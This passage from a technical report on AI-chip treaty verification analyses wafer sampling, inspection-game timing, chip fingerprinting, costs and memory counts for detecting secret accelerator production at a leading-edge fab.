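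How late detection can come depends on how long the other parties have to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this time may shrink while an agreement is in force. In Gan's model, two rival countries pause the development of their most capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. Once the time available to respond falls below 6.89 months, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring than the two countries would be willing to pay for. In this example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause.

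Gan's numbers are illustrative assumptions about AI research, not chip production, but a fab inspectorate would face the same time pressure. If it had to report a steady programme within 5.74 months instead of 12, its chance of doing so would fall from 92 to 62 percent. Cutting the laboratory's turnaround from eight weeks to two would raise that chance to 73 percent. With an eight-week turnaround, inspectors would have to test about 43,000 wafers a year to reach 95 percent.

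A state that has decided to leave the treaty needs to avoid detection only until it withdraws. It could start making accelerators under false names and withdraw before they reach the gate. Sampling at the gate reveals nothing about unfinished wafers, and the illustrative fab has about 300,000 of them on its floor.

A state would probably leave a treaty only for a large number of chips, so even a small sample of unfinished wafers from the fab floor would help. Suppose a tenth of the unfinished wafers are false, which is enough for 1.2 million accelerators, and half of these are far enough along to recognise. Inspectors who tested 59 random wafers would have a 95 percent chance of identifying at least one false wafer. The treaty could also require notice of withdrawal and continue inspections until the withdrawal took effect. Processing takes 13 weeks and laboratory testing takes eight, so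 a notice period of 21 weeks would cover every wafer the operator had started before giving notice. A state could expel the inspectors instead, but the other parties would know at once that something was wrong.

### False alarms accumulate too

If an honest fab has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, its chance of at least one is 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years. With five such fabs, the chance that at least one has a false alarm within a year is 45 percent. A treaty that limits false alarms therefore has to specify the period and the number of fabs the limit covers. A limit of 1 percent per fab per year allows only about 0.08 percent a month, and still adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years.

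Monthly reporting doesn't lower the chance of detection in pass-or-fail sampling, because each wafer gets the same test whether inspectors report in March or in December, but it does weaken tests that rely on averages. In the earlier example of an operator who hides one good die on every second accelerator wafer, the D statistic had a 96 percent chance of detecting the falsification from a year's sample of 238 wafers, with a 1 percent false alarm probability. If inspectors instead ran a separate test each month on about 20 wafers, with alarm limits that kept the yearly false alarm probability at 1 percent, their chance of detection over the year would fall to just under 80 percent, assuming the systematic error stayed the same all year. Inspectors could sensibly run both tests and divide the permitted false alarm probability between them, to catch large falsifications early and small ones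 at the end of the year.

### Games in which the operator counts the visits

Inspectors at the gate sample every day, but they can visit the fab floor only occasionally and have to decide when to go. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events within a fixed period. One of its examples is an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production. Dresher models the problem as a game in which the operator can see each inspection and count how many are left.

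Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, includes a case small enough to solve by hand. There are two periods, inspectors can make one inspection, and the operator can cheat once. The operator gains one unit if it cheats undetected and loses one if inspectors catch it, and the inspectors' payoff is the reverse. Their payoffs depend on what both sides do in the first period:

| | Operator waits | Operator cheats now |
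|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

If inspectors use their only inspection while the operator waits, it can cheat safely in the second period. If they save the inspection and the operator waits, they can inspect in the second period, so it stays honest. Let p be the probability that they inspect now. The operator does equally well by waiting or cheating when

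−p = p − (1 − p), which gives p = 1/3

Inspectors should therefore save the inspection two times out of three, because it deters cheating only while it is unused. The operator can still expect to gain a third of a unit. If the operator couldn't see whether the inspection had taken place, inspectors could toss a coin to choose the period, and the operator's expected gain would be zero. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that seeing the inspections also benefits the operator in longer versions of the game.

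With one inspection in twelve months and the same payoffs, inspectors should choose each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13. The last month gets twice the weight because an operator who reaches it without having seen an inspection knows one will happen that month and stays honest. The operator then loses only the unit it could have gained, whereas if caught in an earlier month it loses two units, one for the missed gain and one for the penalty.

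Von Stengel also extended Dresher's game to an operator who can cheat several times for different rewards. A thief of nuclear material, for example, gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. The best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, provided that the penalty at each step is proportional to the operator's potential gain from that step. This would be useful at a fab, where inspectors never know what they have missed. However, a treaty with the same penalty for the first false lot as for the last would not meet the condition.

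If inspectors can commit to the schedule in advance, the operator stays honest as long as any inspections remain. A treaty that allows a known number of floor visits a year therefore creates a period after the last visit when the operator can cheat without risking inspection. Inspectors could avoid this by deciding at random each week whether to visit, with no fixed yearly total.

### When to make a surprise visit

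In another group of games, the operator tries to delay detection for as long as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a thorough stocktaking at the end of the year reveals any violation, and that inspectors can make one visit before then. During that visit, the inspectors miss a violation in progress with probability β. The operator can start cheating at the beginning of the year or wait until just after the visit.

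Let t be the date of the visit as a fraction of the year. If the operator starts at once, inspectors detect the violation after t with probability 1 − β and after a full year with probability β, so the average delay is (1 − β)t + β. If the operator waits, the delay is 1 − t. Inspectors do best when the two are equal:

t = (1 − β)/(2 − β)

If the visit never misses a violation, the best date for it is the middle of the year, and the operator has six months before detection. If the visit misses 20 percent of violations, the best date is about 11 June and the average delay is 6.7 months. If the operator has to choose its starting date in advance and cannot react to the visit, inspectors can reduce the average delay to 4.4 months by choosing a random date in the first 63 percent of the year, provided the visit never misses.

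With k visits and an operator who can react to them, the average delay is 1/(1 + k(1 − β)) of a year. Inspectors can shorten it with more visits or with larger samples that miss less. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the two for a site with 100 items, where a cheat has to falsify three and inspectors want an average delay of 2.9 months:

| Visits a year | Items checked per visit | Items checked a year |
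|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 18 | 126 |

Seven visits are the cheapest of these options only if the fixed cost of a visit is less than the cost of checking six items. Four visits are the cheapest if that fixed cost is more than the cost of checking twenty. On a fab floor, where inspectors have to change into cleanroom suits but can read a wafer's number in seconds, a few large visits would probably cost less than many small ones.

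Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, added false alarms to an inspection game with two visits. In their numerical example, each visit misses half of all violations. Without false alarms, the best dates for the visits are 25 and 50 percent of the way through the year. With false alarms, they are earlier, at 16 and 37 percent. Avenhaus and Krieger nevertheless conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when they plan their visits. That conclusion seems wrong for the example, in which false alarms are frequent and harmful, but right for a careful inspectorate. With a false alarm probability of 1 percent per visit, the same formulas move the dates by less than five days.

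### The closest calculation for AI chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a scheme for data centres that also relies on accumulating small chances of detection. Software built into each AI chip would record a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce records of the training that led to each fingerprinted model. Finding one chip with a fingerprint from a prohibited training run would be enough to expose that run.

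The number of chips that inspectors have to check in each monitoring period is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))) × Tₘ/T

Here p is the required detection probability, C is the number of chips the owner has, and a is the number of operations a chip can perform per day. H is the size of the run in operations, T is its length in days, Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period, and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip records per day. The fraction H/(aTC) is the share of the owner's chips that the run occupies. The bracketed term after it is the chance that one of those chips has recorded at least one fingerprint within a monitoring period.

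In the earlier example, 314 H100s among 100,000 chips carry out a year-long run of about 10^25 operations. With one fingerprint every ten days on average and 30-day periods, each check has a 0.298 percent chance of success. Inspectors make 771 checks a year, or about 63 per period, so they have only a 17 percent chance of detection in any single period.

Shavit's results for other runs and stocks, again for 90 percent detection, are:

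| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
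| Projected | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the first half would not prove that the owner had exceeded the limit. H is therefore the size of the second half.

An owner gains little chance of avoiding detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each check is less likely to find one of those chips, but inspectors have time to make more checks. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Repeated checks are possible because the chips stay in the data centre and keep their fingerprints. Inspectors at a fab gate can't repeat their checks in this way, because each wafer leaves and takes the evidence with it.

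Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10^25 operations. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

The world's stock of AI chips has since outgrown that assumption. For Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips, the same method gives an estimate of about 156 inspectors if the chips are as fast as an H100 and 469 if they are three times as fast. Some proposed limits are also stricter. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, over 1,500 inspectors would be needed to check more than 1.5 million chips a year, even if the chips were only as fast as an H100. The recording software was only a proposal in 2023, and chips without it would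 have to stay outside the system or have it installed later.

Later proposals rely less on sampling individual chips. Scher and colleagues propose gathering most AI chips in monitored data centres. They expect that sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that sites with 10,000 would probably be fairly easy, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips in a data centre by their identifiers and comparing its power use with what those chips should draw. An unexplained difference could point to undeclared chips.

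Shavit's scheme also depends on monitoring the supply chain. If a fab hid 10,000 accelerators and their owner kept them out of declared data centres, they would never be part of C, and no number of checks would find them.

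## A complete plan for one leading-edge fab

A full inspection plan combines the count, the random draw, the two stages of testing and the alarm rule, and sets a number for each. The numbers here are for the illustrative fab, so they are useful only as far as it resembles real fabs.

### How real fabs differ

An output of 100,000 wafers a month is realistic for a leading-edge fab, but several sites are larger. TSMC calls a fab "giga" if it can make more than 100,000 wafers a month. Its six such fabs, some of which run older processes, had a combined capacity of over 13 million wafers in 2025, an average of about 180,000 a month each. Its main site for three-nanometre chips is Fab 18 in southern Taiwan. The company builds in phases of 25,000 wafers a month, according to the industry newsletter Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), so eight phases there would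 make 200,000. Estimates of TSMC's total three-nanometre output differ. TechNode (2026) put monthly capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers in the second quarter, while TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported nearly 150,000 wafer starts a month in the first half of the year. Intel's most advanced fab is much smaller, at around 40,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026).

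Real fabs also share work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC is moving some process layers to other fabs to free up three-nanometre capacity. A central system coordinates TSMC's largest sites, and Tom's Hardware expects this to make it easier to transfer production between them. As with SMIC's connected fabs, the operator should therefore keep one list for all sites that exchange wafers, and inspectors should count each transfer at both ends.

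Wafer prices are uncertain because TSMC keeps them secret. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a three-nanometre wafer, while TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who put it at $25,000 to $27,000. TechNode reported that TSMC was planning to raise prices by up to a further 15 percent in the second half of 2026. At $25,000 a wafer, the illustrative fab's yearly output is worth $30 billion, and the 250 false wafers are worth only $6.25 million.

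The biggest change since 2025 is that leading-edge fabs make far more AI accelerators, which then took only about a tenth of advanced capacity. In 2026, accelerators and the processors and network chips that go with them take up just under 60 percent of TSMC's three-nanometre output, and Chiam and colleagues expect 86 percent in 2027. With that much legal production, an operator can hide accelerators more easily by understating its yield than by mislabelling wafers. If half of the illustrative fab's wafers were permitted accelerators, the operator could hide 10,000 dies by reporting one working die too few on every 60th wafer. No comparison of averages would detect that. Inspectors could retest about 4,100 of the dies that the operator had declared bad. But if 1 percent of honestly rejected dies passed a second test, inspectors would find about 41 working dies at an honest fab and 44 at a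 cheating one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

New accelerators also use much more silicon than the H100. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips from a quarter of the 437,000 three-nanometre wafers it starts for smartphones in 2026. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure may be this low because it includes the supporting processors and network chips, which use the same process. Hiding 10,000 Rubins would take about 1,560 wafers, and inspectors could catch that with a sample of about 2,300. However, if one Rubin does the work of six H100s, a secret programme would need only about 260 wafers to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which is close to the illustrative 250.

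Finally, a real fab makes many more products than the few in the example. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. A single leading-edge fab makes only some of these, but inspectors there could still need hundreds of reference pictures.

### The plan line by line

This plan uses a quick infrared picture as the first test and a teardown as the second.

| Step | Rule | Figure |
|---|---|---|
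| Goal | Catch 10,000 hidden accelerators a year, at 40 good dies per wafer | 250 false wafers |
| Detection probability | 95 percent if the image check works, 50 percent if a disguise defeats it | – |
| List | Every numbered wafer that leaves the line, including test wafers, engineering wafers and scrap | 1,200,000 a year |
| Balance | Wafers started must equal wafers shipped, scrapped and added to the floor | Exact |
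| Strata | One for each declared product, to match reference pictures; the same sampling fraction in all | 1.58 percent |
| Draw | One draw a day of individual wafers, after the operator commits to the list and both sides exchange secret numbers | 52 a day |
| First test | Infrared picture of every drawn wafer | 19,000 a year |
| Second test | Teardown of every suspect wafer and a random share of the others | 190 + 3,700 a year |
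| Good dies | Electrical test of every drawn wafer declared as a permitted accelerator | About 320 a year, if the fab makes 20,000 |
| Alarm rule | A wafer is false if it fails two blind teardowns and the operator cannot explain it; one false wafer fails the inspection | 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm a year |
| Deadline | Laboratory result before the lot leaves packaging | Eight weeks |
| Floor visits | A one-in-four chance of a visit each week, and always after 12 weeks without one; inspectors read 1,000 wafer numbers | About 13 a year |

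The plan uses the error rates assumed earlier. The image check detects 80 percent of false wafers and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones, while each teardown detects 95 percent of false wafers and wrongly fails one in 1,000 true ones. The plan needs slightly more wafers than the earlier two-phase example because a false wafer now has to fail two teardowns.

No stratum gets a lower sampling fraction, because the process flows at a leading-edge fab are too similar. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's three-nanometre process reuses 85 to 90 percent of the machines from its five-nanometre one, and both processes can make accelerators.

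If the operator spreads 250 unlisted wafers over the year, the floor visits have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one, provided inspectors can reach the whole floor.

### Sample sizes for other goals

The next table shows how many wafers inspectors would need if the parties chose a different goal or detection probability, or if the fab had a different yield. The figures are for a single test that makes no errors. The illustrative yield is 63 percent, and the last two rows are for 95 percent detection.

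| | 1,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| False wafers at illustrative yield | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Sample for 50 percent detection | 32,815 | 3,323 | 333 |
| Sample for 90 percent detection | 105,587 | 11,002 | 1,105 |
| Sample for 95 percent detection | 135,514 | 14,294 | 1,438 |
| Sample at 50 percent yield | 104,138 | 11,079 | 1,114 |
| Sample at 80 percent yield | 166,931 | 17,841 | 1,797 |

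With a goal of 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would take about four wafers a day, which would burden few operators. With a goal of 1,000, they would destroy 11 percent of the fab's output, worth $3.4 billion. A reliable image check would make the lower goal affordable. Inspectors would photograph about 188,000 wafers and take apart only the roughly 1,900 that looked suspicious. However, they would have almost no protection against disguise.

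### What three versions would cost

Inspectors could take apart the whole sample, photograph the sample and take apart only a few wafers, or photograph every wafer as it leaves the fab. The cost estimates use $25,000 per wafer, which is within the range of published figures. The estimate for microscope time is 36 hours per wafer, the time Puschner and colleagues needed for a patch of a 28-nanometre chip. A patch of a three-nanometre chip could take longer.

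The other assumptions are guesses:

- A microscope runs 75 percent of the time and costs $400,000 a year, including its purchase price spread over five years.
- A teardown takes eight hours of staff time.
- An infrared picture takes ten minutes, and a camera station costs $100,000 a year.
- One person can watch five stations if inspectors photograph every wafer.
- Two inspectors are at the gate at all times, which takes 11 people.
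- Each person works 1,600 hours a year and costs $200,000.

Photographing every wafer would produce 12,000 false alarms a year if the image check wrongly flags 1 percent of true wafers. If inspectors took all of those apart along with the 3,700 random wafers, they would destroy almost as many as in the first version. The third version therefore adds a slower second picture of each flagged wafer, which takes an hour, clears 99 percent of the true ones and still flags 95 percent of the false ones. These figures are also guesses, and nobody has shown that such a test exists.

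| | Teardown of the whole sample | Images of the sample, some teardowns | Images of every wafer, some teardowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers photographed a year | 0 | 19,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Wafers destroyed a year | 15,839 | 3,890 | 3,820 |
| Microscopes | 87 | 22 | 21 |
| Staff | 91 | 33 | 64 |
| Cost a year | $449 million | $113 million | $120 million |
| Smallest output caught with at least 95 percent probability | 10,000 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators | 120 accelerators |
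| Chance of catching 10,000 if a disguise defeats the images | 95 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

These totals leave out the floor visits and the electrical tests of permitted accelerators. The most expensive version costs only 1.5 percent of the value of the fab's output. But customers would lose more than the price of the wafers, because a fully booked fab cannot quickly replace them.

The second version is the best choice for now. The third could catch far smaller amounts for just $7 million more, but it depends entirely on an image check that researchers have tried only on finished chips. Operators would also object to inspectors photographing every design they make. An inspectorate could start with the second version, measure how well the image check works on 19,000 real wafers a year, and move to the third if the results are good.

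Lost wafers make up 86 percent of the second version's cost, though the laboratory needs only a few dies from each. If inspectors escorted each wafer to the packaging plant and took those dies after the wafer was cut, the operator could sell the remaining dies. The yearly cost might then fall to about $25 million. The packaging plant would have to admit inspectors and handle these wafers separately.

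### Which input matters most

The goal quantity affects the sample size far more than any other input. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values. With all inputs at those values, the sample size is 14,294.

| Input | Range | Wafers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100,000 to 1,000 accelerators | 1,438 to 135,514 |
| Accelerators per wafer | About 6 (Rubin) to 53 (H100 at 85 percent yield) | About 2,300 to 18,871 |
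| Detection probability | 50 to 99 percent | 3,323 to 21,903 |
| Fab output | 40,000 to 200,000 wafers a month | 5,718 to 28,588 |
| False wafers that the test recognises | 100 to 50 percent | 14,294 to 28,588 |

Cost depends more on how much protection the parties want against a disguise. In the second version, inspectors could raise the detection probability from 95 to 99 percent for about $3 million a year, because they would mostly take more pictures. Raising the chance of detecting a perfect disguise from 50 to 90 percent would require them to take apart over 12,000 wafers, and the total cost would rise to about $350 million. An inspectorate with spare money should therefore spend it first on the separate team that tries to fool the image check.

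### Counting memory or finished packages

Accelerators may be easier to count at a later stage of production. Most of them go through a packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS, which joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory on a shared silicon base. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. Phone processors don't normally go through CoWoS, so inspectors at that stage would need to do little more than count.

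Using the fab sample worldwide would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that fabs completed about 1.1 million three- and five-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If they kept up that output for a year, applying the second version to all of it would cost around $410 million. If three memory companies use ten plants between them (a guess), 110 gate inspectors could count all high-bandwidth memory for $22 million. Tom's Hardware lists 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan for TSMC alone. If there are 20 such plants worldwide (another guess), counting at all of them would cost about $44 million.

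Memory is the better place to start because packaging is spreading to more companies. TrendForce (2026) reports that customers short of CoWoS capacity are turning to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to a rival Intel process, although Koopmanschap and Barten saw no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a similar scale. It cites an estimate that TSMC's partners will add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, when TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that TSMC's output may grow to at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

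A count at either place has to be very accurate. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that more than 98 percent of packages succeed. If 2 percent fail and the world makes 5 million accelerators a year, about 100,000 packages fail annually, ten times the number a cheat wants to hide. Inspectors would have to examine the failed packages too, and match the memory stacks inside them to the makers' records.

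Old stocks of memory are a greater weakness. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls took effect. Equipping 10,000 hidden accelerators with five stacks each would use less than 1 percent of that. Some accelerators also don't need this memory. Groq's early designs, for example, kept their data in memory on the processor itself. Samsung has orders for a newer Groq chip that Nvidia sells, according to Zeng (2026).

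Memory counts and fab samples therefore work best together. An operator that understates its yield needs extra memory for the surplus dies, so inspectors can detect the understatement by counting memory, but not by sampling at the fab. A state that stockpiled memory before the treaty can get around the memory count, but it still has to get false wafers past the inspectors at the fab gate.

### Faults that would void the plan

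A clean result is valid only if inspectors and the operator followed the plan as written. If inspectors find one of the faults below, they have to set aside all their clean results since the last date on which they know that part of the plan worked.

| Fault | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The list omits wafers | Inspectors find an unlisted number on the floor, or lithography counters record passes that no listed wafer explains |
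| Unfinished wafers leave through another site | Departures from one site do not match arrivals at the other |
| Someone can predict or steer the draw | Repeating the calculation gives different wafers, one day has two draws, or some products come up far less often than their share of the list |
| The operator changes the list after the draw | The list no longer matches its hash |
| Inspectors take whole lots for convenience | The 19,000 wafers come from far fewer than the expected 15,800 lots |
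| Someone destroys chosen wafers | Six or more break or vanish in a year, when accidents would explain about two |
| A reference picture is false | The picture matches the wafer but not a finished chip that inspectors bought on the open market |
| The image check is too weak | It recognises fewer than 80 percent of the false wafers that a separate team has prepared |
| Technicians overlook or suppress positives | The image check flags nothing for a month, when about 16 flags are normal, or a year passes without a positive teardown, when about four are normal |
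| The assumed yield is too low | The packaging plant receives more than 40 good dies per accelerator wafer on average |
| Results come too late | Lots leave the packaging plant before the laboratory reports |
| Testing stops early | The number of completed tests is lower than the number of wafers drawn |
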